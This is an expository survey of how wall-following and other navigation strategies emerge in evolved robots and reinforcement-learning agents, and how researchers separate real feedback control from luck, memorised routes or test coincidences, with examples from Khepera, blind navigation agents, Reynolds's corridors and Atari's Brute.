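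Matarić's later textbook defines emergent behaviour as structured behaviour that is apparent at the observer's level and absent at the controller's. Applying this takes an observer to notice the pattern and access to the inside of the controller, to check that nothing there specifies it. Her example is a robot with two whiskers and four rules:

- If the left whisker bends, turn right.
- If the right whisker bends, turn left.
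- If both bend, back up and turn left.
- Otherwise, keep going.

Matarić writes that this robot reliably follows a wall when it is beside one, although its controller contains nothing about walls. She also reports that critics consider this an indirect way of programming that exploits the environment, rather than emergence.

A more serious doubt is whether the robot follows the wall at all, in the sense of controlling its distance from it. None of the four rules turns it back towards a wall it has left. If the wall bends away, both whiskers are free and the robot drives straight on, like any pure obstacle avoider. It will stay near the wall only if something else brings it back, such as an inward curve or a slight pull in its wheels. Steels's robot has a behaviour that seeks the wall, so it can correct errors in both directions. Under definitions of emergence that don't require surprise,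 both robots' behaviour is emergent, but only Steels's robot has rules that would control its distance from the wall.

These definitions are also harder to apply to an evolved network than to a short list of rules. A table of connection weights has no entry for walls, so on a quick inspection almost anything the network does would qualify as emergent. Closer analysis might reveal a unit whose activity rises with distance from the wall and which drives the steering. Under Steels's definition the wall-following would then not be emergent, because the controller makes causal use of that distance, but the same finding would be strong evidence of real control.

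### How much the experimenter asked for

We can avoid most of these difficulties by asking how much of the wall-following was put in by people. The answer is a matter of degree, and a reader can usually find it in the description of the experiment, regardless of whether anyone was surprised by the behaviour.

| Origin of the wall-following | Example | What remains to be explained |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer wrote it into the controller | Bullen and Ranjan's simulated robot, which turns away from or towards a wall at a set range | Only how well it works |
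| The experimenter rewarded it directly | Koza's evolved programs and Lin and colleagues' fuzzy controllers | How the controller does it |
| Nobody mentioned it, but it helped to earn the reward | The imaginary maze robot, scored only on progress towards the exit | Why selection favoured it over other ways to reach the exit |
| The agent adopted it although the reward appeared to favour straighter paths | Blind navigation agents trained by reinforcement learning | Why an apparently worse route won |

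The scale measures what people requested, which differs slightly from what Steels and Matarić meant by emergence. Toto belongs near the top of the table because Matarić built boundary tracing into its basic navigation. But she achieved the tracing with reflexes, and by her own definition it is as emergent as any behaviour lower in the table.

Placing an experiment on the scale requires knowing its whole set-up, including the rules for ending a trial. Lin and colleagues stopped a trial if any sensor read less than 1 cm, which they treated as a collision, or if a side sensor read more than 6 cm, which meant the robot was leaving the wall. Suppose they had deleted both wall terms from the fitness function and scored only distance travelled. A robot that left the wall would still have had its trial cut short and lost the chance to travel farther. Wall-following would have seemed to evolve without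 being rewarded, even though the stopping rule favoured it.

The cases in the lower half of the table also need to be described more cautiously. Lin and colleagues measured the robot's distance to the wall at every training step, so they at least had a record of how well it kept that distance. When walls are not part of the reward, the term "wall-following" usually comes from a person who watches the robot's path afterwards and recognises a pattern. That person may describe the path correctly but be wrong about what the controller uses to produce it.

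### Robust and fragile emergence

Emergent behaviour can be very dependable, but it can also fail badly. Ronald and Sipper call pattern-classifying neural networks emergent partly because they can handle new patterns, a strength that the observer can't fully explain from the weights. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, they imagine a face-recognition scanner that succeeds 98.5% of the time in the laboratory but only 2.3% of the time on its first day at the entrance to city hall, where the lighting is different. The network is equally emergent in both places, so knowing that it was emergent would not have helped anyone predict the failure.

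Matarić notes that a simple robot with rules for turning away from obstacles can get stuck in a corner, swinging back and forth. Nobody programmed this structured behaviour, and by her definition it is emergent. She says that whether such behaviour is a bug or a feature depends entirely on what the observer wants. The same few rules might lead a robot along a wall for several metres and then trap it in the corner.

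Emergence is therefore not evidence of control. An open-loop robot may happen to run beside a wall, and so may a robot whose body slides along whatever it touches. Either could surprise an observer, who might find no rule about walls in the controller. Conversely, an engineer can write a few lines of code that hold a robot 20 cm from a wall, and the resulting behaviour is controlled but not emergent.

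Ronald and Sipper conclude from their test that an emergent component in a product should trigger a strict review of how the manufacturer has tested it. Engineers trust classical designs because they rest on well-understood theory and the conditions under which that theory holds are known. Emergent methods have no such known limits. The same problem applies to an evolved wall-follower. The linear model can predict the speed or delay at which its steering will become unstable, but only after someone has shown that the robot steers by its distance from the wall.

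## How selection arrives at boundary tracking

Selection acts only on scores, so to explain why robots evolve to follow walls without being rewarded for it, we have to find out why steering in response to the wall would score better than the alternatives. We also have to explain how a population of random controllers could reach that behavior through small changes, because selection can only build on variants that have already appeared and done reasonably well.

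### Why a link to the wall can spread

Suppose a maze robot can begin from ten starting conditions. Controller A runs a fixed sequence of turns that reaches the exit from only one of them. Controller B steers by the wall and reaches the exit from six, including the one that works for A. If every trial uses that shared condition, A and B score the same and selection cannot separate them. If each trial instead uses one of the ten at random, and each success leaves five offspring, A's line halves on average each generation (0.1 × 5 = 0.5), while B's triples (0.6 × 5 = 3) until it fills the population. Varied trials therefore favour controllers that use their sensors, as long as the readings differ in ways that matter for the score.

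Selection also stops maintaining a link once it no longer affects the score. Floreano and Keller describe an experiment in which predator robots evolved to catch prey robots and the prey evolved to escape. In one simulated run, the predators lost the ability to detect and avoid walls because they nearly always caught the prey before they could hit one. Some generations later, the prey began to run along the walls at full speed. The predators then evolved to back against a wall and wait, and the prey's infrared sensors detected them too late because their bodies reflected less light than the white walls. After some more generations, the prey stopped running along the walls, which no longer helped them survive, and instead spun on the spot and backed away when a predator came near.

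### What makes walls worth following

Short-range sensing is probably the most important condition. In an empty room 10 m square, a robot that can sense walls only within half a metre gets no reading over 81% of the floor. Selection can only favour fixed habits there, such as driving straight or curving gently. Links between sensing and steering can affect the score only near the walls.

Varied starting positions add to this advantage. Two robots that start in different parts of the room and drive straight ahead will both reach a wall. From then on their sensor readings are much alike, so one steering rule can work for many starting positions. A robot with little memory benefits most, because it doesn't have to work out where it began.

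Agents cannot rely on memorised routes in unfamiliar layouts, but every enclosed layout has a boundary, and doors and exits are gaps in it. Selection for boundary tracking also requires a reward that does not penalise detours too heavily, since a route along the wall is usually longer than the direct one.

If those conditions change, selection can produce quite different strategies. In *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2026) evolved simulated agents that had to find a hidden patch at a fixed place in a square room. Each agent cast eight rays, each identifying the wall or other agent it hit. The score was the time to reach the patch, plus the remaining distance if the agent failed. Up to five untrained agents shared the room, some walking straight to the patch and the rest wandering at random.

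Govoni and Romanczuk ran evolution 40 times in each condition. To find out what each evolved agent relied on, they tested it alone and then with one other agent standing on the patch, averaging over 5,000 starting positions per test. With at least two direct walkers in the training room, the typical agent came to depend on others to reach the patch quickly. Some agents just followed others, while some navigated by the walls until they were near the patch and then used the other agents to find it, a mixture the experimenters had not expected. With three to five direct walkers, about a third of the runs still produced agents that navigated on their own.

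The score had no term for walls or other agents, so the training environment determined which source of information helped agents score well. Chance also mattered, since runs with identical settings ended in different strategies. These agents could recognise each wall from across the room and the patch never moved, so they could use the walls as landmarks without travelling along them.

### The Khepera and collision-free driving

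The best-known early experiments on evolved navigation didn't produce wall-following, although readers could easily assume they did. In 1994, Floreano and Mondada evolved controllers for the Khepera robot in a closed loop of corridors. The robot had eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other. Each sensor fed an input neuron, and the input neurons drove two output neurons that set the speed and direction of the wheels. The genome coded only the strengths of these connections.

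Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, restate the fitness function as an average over the T control steps of a trial:

F = (1/T) Σ Ω(t) · Φ(t)

The first factor rewards fast, straight movement:

Ω(t) = (|ωₗ| + |ωᵣ|) / 2ωₘ × (1 − |ωₗ − ωᵣ| / 2ωₘ)

Here ωₗ and ωᵣ are the speeds of the left and right wheels, and ωₘ is the maximum speed. The second factor rewards distance from obstacles:

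Φ(t) = 1 − max φᵢ(t) / φₘ

The reading φᵢ of each distance sensor rises as an obstacle gets closer, φₘ is the highest possible reading, and the maximum is over all the sensors. A robot driving straight at full speed in the open scores 1 at each step. One spinning on the spot at full speed scores 0, because its wheels turn in opposite directions and the second part of Ω is zero. A robot moving at half speed in the open scores 0.5, which falls to 0.3 if a nearby wall raises one sensor to 40% of its maximum.

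The formula uses the absolute wheel speeds, so driving backwards scores as much as driving forwards. The robot was round and its wheels could turn either way, but the best robots in all three populations of 80 drove with their six-sensor side in front. Robots that drove the other way were more likely to run into corners, and so less likely to reproduce. Most of the robots were driving without collisions in under 100 generations.

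The best robots settled at about half their maximum speed, although the formula rewards speed, and another 100 generations made them no faster. The sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, so when the experimenters artificially raised the speed, the robots often collided because they detected walls too late. Under the formula, a half-speed robot that never touches a wall scores 0.5. A full-speed robot scores nothing while pressed against a wall, so it falls below 0.5 if it spends more than half its time there, which is roughly why selection favored the slower speed.

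These results show that selection can fit behaviour to a robot's body and sensors in ways that nobody specified. However, the behaviour that evolved is collision-free navigation, not wall-following. The fitness function, Φ, does not reward a robot for keeping a set distance from a wall, and it penalises every moment the robot spends close to one. In a narrow corridor, obstacle avoidance alone can still look like wall-following.

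### How the same score can favour or exclude wall-following

Trianni and López-Ibáñez repeated the experiment in simulation with a different wheeled robot, the marXbot, in a maze modelled on the original. They started each trial with the robot at a random position and heading, and ran evolution 20 times in each condition. The original formula produced only what they call quick avoidance. The robot drove fast until it met a wall and then spun on the spot, always in the same direction, whether the maze turned left or right. This kept its score high but trapped it in parts of the circuit, and these controllers all visited less than 20% of the maze.

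The next experiment used the average of Ω and the average of Φ as separate objectives instead of multiplying Ω and Φ together. Selection kept robots that offered good compromises between the two, which produced a much wider range of behaviour. Some robots drove fast and ignored obstacles, while some avoided obstacles but did not navigate. Some avoided obstacles at speed, as before, and others followed the nearest wall, on the left or the right, and explored the maze very well.

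The wall-followers gave up some speed to hold a steady distance from the wall. This trade scores poorly when the factors are multiplied at each step. Suppose a wall-follower has a speed factor of 0.6 and a distance factor of 0.7 at every step, for a score of 0.42. A quick avoider that scores 0.9 in the open and nothing during the fifth of its time that it spends turning would average 0.72. The avoider would win even if it never left one end of the maze, because the formula doesn't measure exploration.

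The experimenters also tried weighted sums of the two averages, which occasionally produced wall-following, but less often than treating the averages as separate objectives. Every run had random starting positions and short-range sensors, so those conditions aren't enough by themselves to produce wall-following. The scoring also has to let a slower robot that spends its time near walls survive selection. The comparison doesn't show that the original Khepera got stuck in the same way, because the robot and the details of the maze were different.

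### Animats that stop and go along walls

Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2018), in *How swarm size during evolution impacts the behavior, generalizability, and brain complexity*, rewarded simulated agents for a task that wall-following makes easier. The agents, called animats, lived on a 32-by-32 grid split into two rooms joined by a narrow gate. Each animat had one sensor for walls and one for other animats, both limited to the cell directly ahead. Four hidden on/off nodes served as memory, and two motors let the animat turn, stand still or move forward.

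An animat earned 1 point for passing through the gate, but could not earn another for the next 100 time steps. It lost 0.075 points for each step in which it shared a cell with another animat. A trial lasted 500 steps, so an animat could earn about 5 points at most. Fischer and colleagues tested every genome 30 times from random positions and headings. They compared swarms of 72, 54, 36 and 18 identical animats with animats living alone, and ran 30 separate evolutions of 10,000 generations for each size.

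The most common result was stop-and-go wall-following, and most of the swarms that scored well used it. An animat that senses only one cell ahead can't detect the gate from across the room, but the gate is an opening in a wall, so following the wall will bring it there. The 100-step wait also removes much of the disadvantage of the detour, because an animat that takes 90 steps to get back to the gate scores as much as one that takes 10.

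The forward-facing sensor may explain the stopping and starting. An animat moving parallel to a wall gets no reading from it, so it would have to turn toward the wall to detect it. Fischer and colleagues identified the strategy from animations and maps of where the animats spent their time, and this evidence can't confirm the explanation. The maps show that animats in large swarms moved more slowly along the walls, while those in small swarms paused at only a few places, mainly corners.

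Only animats that evolved alone reached high scores with qualitatively different strategies. They responded less to the wall, and Fischer and colleagues suggest they may have relied on memory instead, which was possible because the rooms never changed. These animats scored lower when the experimenters put them into swarms because they kept moving forward into other animats, whereas animats that had evolved in swarms turned away.

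Wall-following was more common when animats shared a room with others, even though the sensors and rooms were the same. It isn't clear why. All the members of a swarm were copies of each other, so they may have tended to circle the room in the same direction, which would reduce head-on collisions. Other animats would also make a memorised route less reliable.

### When evolution misses a solution along the wall

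A strategy that works well can fail to evolve because its early forms score badly. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) gave seven simulated robots the task of gathering into one cluster in a 3 m by 3 m arena. The robots detected obstacles from 10 cm away and one another from 25 cm. Their fitness depended on their average distance from the centre of the group at the end of a trial.

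Gomes and colleagues compared ordinary selection with novelty search, which rewards controllers for behaving differently from those already seen, regardless of how well they do the task. In the version that found solutions along the wall, they recorded the robots' average distance from the centre of the group every 5 seconds. This gave a list of 50 numbers for each controller. The novelty of a controller x is its average distance from the k most similar lists:

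ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those nearest neighbours, with k = 15. The experimenters ran each method 30 times and tested every controller in 10 trials with different starting positions.

With ordinary selection, the best robots usually drove in large circles and stopped when they met. Novelty search also found this solution, but it commonly found others that used the walls. In one, the robots drove straight until they reached a wall, then waited or followed it, depending on the angle at which they arrived. When they met another robot, they stopped and formed a cluster beside the wall.

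The first half of this strategy, driving to the walls, lowers fitness on its own. Robots scattered evenly over a 3 m square are about 1.15 m from its centre on average. If they all drive to the walls and spread out evenly there, the average rises to about 1.72 m. Ordinary selection will therefore probably discard a mutation that only sends robots to the walls before a second mutation can make them stop when they meet. Novelty search keeps the first mutation because the behaviour it produces is unusual.

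The search records support this explanation. Gomes and colleagues grouped the controllers by how the robots' average distance from the centre changed over time. In some high-scoring groups, that distance was high at first. About 1.5% of the controllers from ordinary selection fell into these groups, compared with about 8% of those from novelty search. Ordinary selection spent about 40% of its effort on behaviour that involved no gathering, compared with about 10% for novelty search.

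Ordinary selection did not find the strategy of using the walls, but its best fitness scores were as high as those of the most successful form of novelty search. Gomes and colleagues note that cockroaches gather along walls, so the strategy clearly works in nature. Whether a population evolves to use the wall depends on how the intermediate steps score as well as on how good the finished strategy is.

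### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

The most thorough study of unrewarded wall-following used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without cameras, touch sensors or distance sensors to reach a given point in detailed 3D replicas of real buildings. At each step, each agent received the goal's position, its own position and its heading, all relative to where it had started. It also received its previous action and a signal when it was close to the goal.

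The agent was a cylinder 20 cm across that could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. An episode succeeded if the agent used its stop action within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Its controller was an LSTM, a neural network that carries memory from one step to the next. Training used 483 buildings and about 2 billion steps.

Stopping at the goal earned a reward of 2.5. Every other step earned

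r = −Δd − 0.001

where Δd is the change in the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal. A step that brings the agent 25 cm closer along that route earns 0.249. The shortest route goes round walls, so an agent that pushes against a wall with the goal directly behind it makes no progress and earns nothing for trying. The reward says nothing about staying near walls, but it does pay the agent for getting round them.

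Training favours reaching the goal even more than reaching it quickly. The progress terms add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever route the agent takes, so an extra 100 steps reduce the total reward by only 0.1, compared with the reward of about 12.5 for reaching a goal 10 m away. Most of the pressure to hurry comes from the discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the value of a reward 100 steps in the future to about 37%.

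Wijmans and colleagues tested the agents in 18 buildings that had played no part in training, with 56 episodes in each, or 1,008 in all. The shortest routes ranged from 1.2 to 30 m, and every one was at least 10% longer than the straight line to the goal. Besides the success rate, they reported a measure of path efficiency called SPL, success weighted by path length:

SPL = average of S × d / max(d, l)

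S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the length of the shortest route and l is the length of the agent's route. A success by a route twice as long as necessary counts as 0.5. (Their appendix prints a minimum where this definition needs a maximum.)

| Navigator | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug algorithm told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

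Wijmans and colleagues gave the Bug algorithm an advantage by telling it at each wall whether left or right was better. The blind agent had no such help and failed in about 5% of episodes, but it still took much more efficient routes overall, so it can't have been following the same simple rule. The agent with a camera, which other researchers had trained on a larger set of buildings, was no more successful but took shorter routes.

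The blind agent spent most of each episode near a wall. This surprised Wijmans and colleagues, since straighter routes would have earned more reward. Their support for this description is videos and drawings of the agent's routes, rather than measurements of how steadily it kept its distance from the wall. Much of the floor in a house is close to a wall anyway, so time spent near walls is fairly weak evidence of wall-following by itself, and their further experiments are much more informative.

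### Why the blind agents follow walls

Wijmans and colleagues proposed that the agent follows walls because it can detect obstacles only by bumping into them and doesn't know the building's layout.

To test the second cause, they trained agents of the same design in three buildings, with each agent in only one. They also replaced the coordinates measured from the starting point with coordinates fixed to the building, so the same coordinates always referred to the same place. These agents learned routes that were almost as short as possible and did not follow walls. They succeeded in 100% of episodes in the building where they had trained and 0% in new ones.

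This control changed both the number of buildings and the coordinates, so it can't show how much each contributed. But both changes help the agent know where it is in a familiar place, which is the factor the hypothesis concerns. The result also shows that blindness alone doesn't make an agent follow walls. These agents couldn't sense walls either, but they could learn where the walls were.

The trained agent's success rate fell to nearly 0% when it could use only its current observation. A single observation gives the agent's position, but it takes at least two positions to tell whether a move was blocked, so an agent without memory may keep pushing against a wall. Performance continued to improve until the agent could draw on about 1,000 past steps, in which it travelled 89 m on average. That is far more memory than it needs to detect a collision.

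Cutting off a trained agent's memory puts it in a situation it never met in training, which may exaggerate the harm. The experimenters therefore also trained agents with limited memory from the beginning. These agents did better than those whose memory was cut off after training, but even with the largest limit tested, 256 steps, they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

To test whether the agents detected collisions, Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from an agent's memory whether its last action had caused one. It was right 98% of the time on new data, compared with 50% for random guessing. A classifier that used only 10 of the 3,072 values in the memory was still right 96% of the time.

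This shows that the agent's memory represents collisions, although the agent has no collision sensor. It is weaker evidence that the agent uses them to steer. The agent's inputs include its previous action and its position, so any network that compares two steps can detect a collision when a forward command is followed by less than 25 cm of movement. To show that the agent uses this information, the experimenters would have had to alter those 10 values during an episode and see whether the agent stopped turning along the wall.

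Another experiment better supports the idea that the agent follows walls because it doesn't know the layout. After an agent had reached its goal in a new building, Wijmans and colleagues copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which they had trained to use such memories. The second agent had the same starting position, goal, sensors and reward, but it took more direct routes and rarely followed walls. Its SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

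The real memory accounts for about 13 points of the 22-point improvement. Second agents given an empty memory, or one produced by an untrained network moved along the same route, scored about 13 points lower than those given the real one. The rest of the improvement may come from dropping the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed, and from starting the second agent with the first one's final heading.

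Knowledge of the building could save so much distance because the first agent took detours. The experimenters examined 216 episodes by hand and found that 62% contained at least one excursion, a roughly loop-shaped stretch of the route. An excursion lasted 101 steps on average and covered about 8 m. The second agent skipped many of these excursions. It also crossed floor that the first had never visited, for instance by going diagonally across a room instead of round two sides of it.

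The blind agent's wall-following is therefore part of a more complex strategy. The agent explores along boundaries while building up a memory of the layout, and a separate network could partly reconstruct a floor plan from that memory. The predicted and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network.

The agents' movements and position readings had no noise. On a real robot, odometry drift would corrupt both the agent's estimate of the goal's location and the signs of a collision. Neither the paper nor its appendix states whether the simulator let an agent slide along a wall after hitting it at an angle. Sliding would carry the agent along the wall without any steering, so some of the apparent wall-following could come from the simulator.

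### Recent agents that use walls or avoid them

Newer work has found similar behaviour in physical robots, though not always with the same explanation. In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to reach individual goals using only a forward-facing depth camera. The reward contained nothing about following walls or other robots. At the exits of a fenced enclosure, the robots often bumped into the fence because of their narrow view, then moved along it until they saw the opening. Zhang and colleagues observed this consistently in simulation and with real robots.

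The paper attributes the pattern to limited sensing and the robots' reaction to collisions, not to a deliberate strategy. One of its figure captions gives a different reason: the robots follow walls to avoid collisions with things they can't see at their sides. These explanations predict different behavior. If the pattern is only a reaction to contact, a robot that never touches the fence has no reason to stay beside it, whereas a robot avoiding unseen obstacles at its sides should move alongside the fence without touching it first.

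Changing what an agent can sense is a more direct way to find out what keeps it near a wall. *Deep reinforcement learning based navigation of a jellyfish-like swimmer in flows* (2025) compares two simulated swimmers, only one of which senses the force and torque that the surrounding water exerts on it. That swimmer approaches an obstacle and uses the wall to turn quickly. The other drifts away because the flow off the obstacle pushes it back. In this setting, a swimmer therefore needs the right sensing and actions to stay near the wall.

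Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce wall-following, even in a task where animals rely on it heavily. In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), mice and artificial agents had to cross an arena to a goal without being caught by a predator. About 70% of the mouse trajectories followed walls, while the artificial agents took direct paths. According to the study, mice come to the task with a long evolutionary history of avoiding risk, whereas the networks learn from scratch. A mouse may therefore stay near walls because doing so protected its ancestors, even if the direct path would be better in this arena.

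Agents that can remember a layout may also stop exploring once they know it. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) combines evolution with reinforcement learning to train agents in randomly generated mazes. The agents often take roundabout routes at first, then switch to nearly the shortest ones on later attempts in the same maze. This fits the result with the blind agents' copied memories, although the study isn't about wall-following. According to the paper, you also can't tell from how quickly an agent reaches its goals whether it has memorised patterns or represents the space.

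A small test in *Near-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments* (2025) shows how easily an observer can misdescribe an evolved strategy. The study evolved a rover that explored several rooms, using the wall to find doorways, and then returned to the exit. When the experimenters moved the exit slightly during a mission, the rover still went back to where it had started. It had been going back through places it had already visited, and the exit had been at the end of that route until it was moved.

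## Success without a control strategy

A controller can reach the exit of a maze without actively controlling its position relative to the walls. It may have scored well by luck, memorised a sequence of actions, depended on a coincidence in the tests, or stayed at the wall through passive contact. These four cases should produce different results when an experimenter changes one thing about the test.

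### Four ways to reach the exit

A lucky score is one that exceeds the controller's true average because the trials happened to go well. Suppose a maze robot would usually get stuck at the second junction, but in its only trial a wheel slipped and nudged it into the right passage. If it runs again from the same starting position in the same maze, with only the evaluation seed changed, it will probably get stuck.

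A memorised action sequence is open-loop behaviour that fits one route, such as twelve steps forward, a left turn and five more steps. Repeating a noise-free trial doesn't expose it, but turning the robot 10 degrees at the start does. In a corridor 1 m wide, a robot that starts in the middle with this error and never corrects its heading reaches the side wall within 3 m.

A controller can also use its sensors and still depend on a coincidence. For example, a robot might turn left whenever it detects a wall ahead, in a maze where every bend on the route goes left. It passes the 10-degree test if it detects walls early enough, and it may also handle longer corridors. In a mirror image of the maze, it turns the wrong way at the first bend.

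Passive wall contact means staying near walls because of how a body moves, without sensing them. A robot whose right wheel runs slightly fast curves left, presses against the wall and may slide along it to the exit. The 10-degree turn doesn't prevent this, because the robot still ends up against the wall. Covering its sensors makes no difference, whereas a robot that steers by sensing the wall would lose its way.

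### Reynolds's corridor experiments

Craig Reynolds's attempts to evolve steering programs provide some of the clearest evidence about brittle controllers, which succeed only while incidental details of their tests stay the same. In *An Evolved, Vision-Based Behavioral Model of Obstacle Avoidance Behaviour* (1994), he used genetic programming to steer a simulated vehicle that moved forward at constant speed, with a limit on how sharply it could turn. The program determined the layout of the vehicle's visual sensors and how their readings affected its steering. Fitness was the number of simulation steps before the vehicle hit something, so no program could score well by sliding along a wall.

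The fitness tests were identical every time, and the programs that evolved were brittle. A program that clears a corner by a millimetre will clear it by the same millimetre in every later test, so it scores as much as one that leaves a wide margin, and selection does not favour the safer program.

Reynolds then added errors to the sensor readings and the steering, but this did not produce a robust controller either. Reynolds concluded that noise appears to discourage brittle solutions, much as extra fitness trials would, and that this makes the problem harder because brittle solutions are easier to evolve. Noise also makes identical programs score differently. When those differences are as large as the differences between good and bad programs, evolution slows markedly.

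The next version of the test, in *Evolution of Corridor Following Behavior in a Noisy World* (Reynolds, 1994), combined noise with other changes. The vehicle started with a random heading and had to travel along a corridor, and some tests used a mirror image of the corridor. Each program faced four trials of up to 16 runs each, and its fitness was its score in the worst trial.

Each change makes a particular shortcut unreliable. Noise spoils manoeuvres that depend on exact timing, and random headings spoil a fixed opening turn. Mirroring penalises a program that favours one side. Scoring a program by its worst trial means that high scores in other trials can't make up for one failure. A program that has an even chance of doing well in each trial has only one chance in sixteen of doing well in all four.

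Cliff and colleagues had similarly scored each robot by its lowest result from eight tests, because the best or average result could be "deceptively high". If a robot scores 80 in seven tests and 0 in the eighth, its average is 70 and its minimum is 0. But scoring by the minimum can eliminate a good controller after one unlucky trial.

Reynolds's runs had very different outcomes. Before any selection, the best of 10,000 random programs scored 76.5%. One run ended with a program of only five elements, which steered by comparing how close obstacles were on the left and right. Another run reached 98.03%, while a larger repeat got stuck at 40%.

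One of the 10,000 random programs scored 76.5%, so a fairly high score in this task is not evidence of long adaptation. That program may have been partly lucky, but short programs that respond sensibly to the walls may also be common enough for a few to appear in a sample of that size. The repeat run that stuck at 40% shows that the method was unreliable even with all the precautions, though it doesn't make the good programs from other runs any less good.

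It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from noise. *Using Perturbation to Improve Robustness of Solution Generated by Genetic Programming* recounts that Reynolds failed to evolve robust programs with noisy sensors and steering, and later obtained more robust ones by fixing the sensors' positions, which made the problem simpler. Noise can lower the scores of brittle programs, but a robust program still has to be easy enough for evolution to find.

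A controller evolved in a single environment can still work in others. Cliff and colleagues evolved robots to move to the centre of a round arena and stay there. One controller worked in a wide range of round arenas, although it evolved in only one. The tests during evolution varied the robot's starting position and heading, and the simulation included noise, so a memorised route would not have scored well.

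### Why five elements are enough

The five-element program is a feedback controller because its steering depends on its current position between the walls. If the vehicle drifts left, the left reading rises and the right reading falls. This difference makes the vehicle turn right until the readings are equal again. The controlled variable is the difference between the readings, which is zero when the vehicle is on the midline and pointing along the corridor.

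The model used earlier for a single wall shows how such a short rule can also be stable. Let y be the vehicle's distance to the left of the midline, h its heading towards the left wall in radians, v its speed and W the width of the corridor. Suppose each sensor points 45 degrees to one side of straight ahead, and its reading falls in proportion to the distance it measures. For small y and h, the difference between the readings is proportional to 2y + W·h. Steering against that difference with gain g gives

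y′ = v·h

h′ = −g(2y + W·h)

and therefore

y″ + gW·y′ + 2gv·y = 0

This is again the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The term gW provides the damping, which comes entirely from the sensors' forward slant, as it does for a robot with a forward-pointing sensor beside a single wall.

At 0.5 m/s in a corridor 1 m wide, a gain of 4 makes the loop critically damped. A vehicle pushed 10 cm off the midline corrects 95% of the error in about 2.4 seconds. The rule also works at bends. In a right-hand bend, the left-hand sensor meets the outer wall sooner than the right-hand one meets the inner wall, so the vehicle turns right. Mirroring the corridor swaps the readings and reverses the turn, so the program needs no separate rule for each side.

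The equation also predicts how the same program would behave in corridors of other widths. In a 0.5 m corridor, the vehicle would overshoot the midline by about 16% of the original error. In a 2 m corridor, it would return without overshooting but take about 5.7 seconds to remove 95% of the error, assuming its sensors reach the walls. Performance therefore changes gradually with width, and the vehicle keeps returning to the middle. A vehicle replaying a memorised path through the original corridor would not tend to return to the middle at any width.

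The rule would fail in some layouts. A vehicle driving squarely at the end wall of a T-junction gets equal readings from both sides and keeps going straight, unless noise tips it one way. At an opening in the right-hand wall, the right-hand reading drops and the vehicle turns into the opening, whether or not the exit lies that way. These are limits of a real control strategy. Anyone who can read the program can predict them, but a score of 98.03% does not show how the program behind it steers.

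### Memorised actions in Atari games

Atari games provide the best-documented case of agents succeeding with memorised actions. The Arcade Learning Environment lets learning programs play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, a console with no source of randomness. In the environment's original form, every game started in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm that exploits deterministic environments. It stores the histories of actions and observations it has tried as a branching tree. Because nothing is random, it can learn exactly what a branch yields by trying it once. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best total score, replays the best path it knows, and occasionally tries a random action in search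 of a better one.

In an earlier comparison, the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. To make memorised sequences unreliable, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At each time step, there is a 0.25 probability that the game repeats the agent's previous action in place of the one it chose. They tested the Brute with and without sticky actions, and did the same with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the values in the Q-learning rule. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training.

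| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. When sticky actions added randomness, the Brute's score fell by about 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores hardly changed. Anyone who saw only the original scores would have judged the Brute the better player of both games.

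Sticky actions do little harm to an agent that responds to the game, because the delays are usually short and the agent can correct for them at its next move. The chance that the old action runs for exactly k extra steps is 0.25ᵏ × 0.75, so the average delay is a third of a step. (The paper prints this formula with the two probabilities swapped.) A memorised maze route with 20 changes of action has a 0.75²⁰ chance, or about 0.3%, of making them all on time.

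Machado and colleagues trained the Brute again with sticky actions, so its low scores show that the method cannot learn well under randomness, but not how a finished sequence copes with a disturbance. Hausknecht and Stone's earlier neuroevolution experiment, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing that. Networks evolved without randomness did much worse once the game became mildly random. Networks evolved with random disturbances were more robust, but scored lower when the game was fully predictable.

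That last result is a problem for anyone who selects controllers by score. If the tests contain no randomness, the brittle networks score higher, and they are better by the measure the experimenter chose. The robust networks score higher only when the tests include the disturbances they evolved to handle.

Varying the start does not rule out memorised action sequences. Some researchers began each game with a random number of idle steps, or from a point in a game played by a person. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still perform well under either scheme, because the game is predictable from the starting state onwards. An agent can recognise the start from its first observations and then run the sequence stored for that start. A maze robot tested from ten fixed positions could likewise succeed with ten memorised routes.

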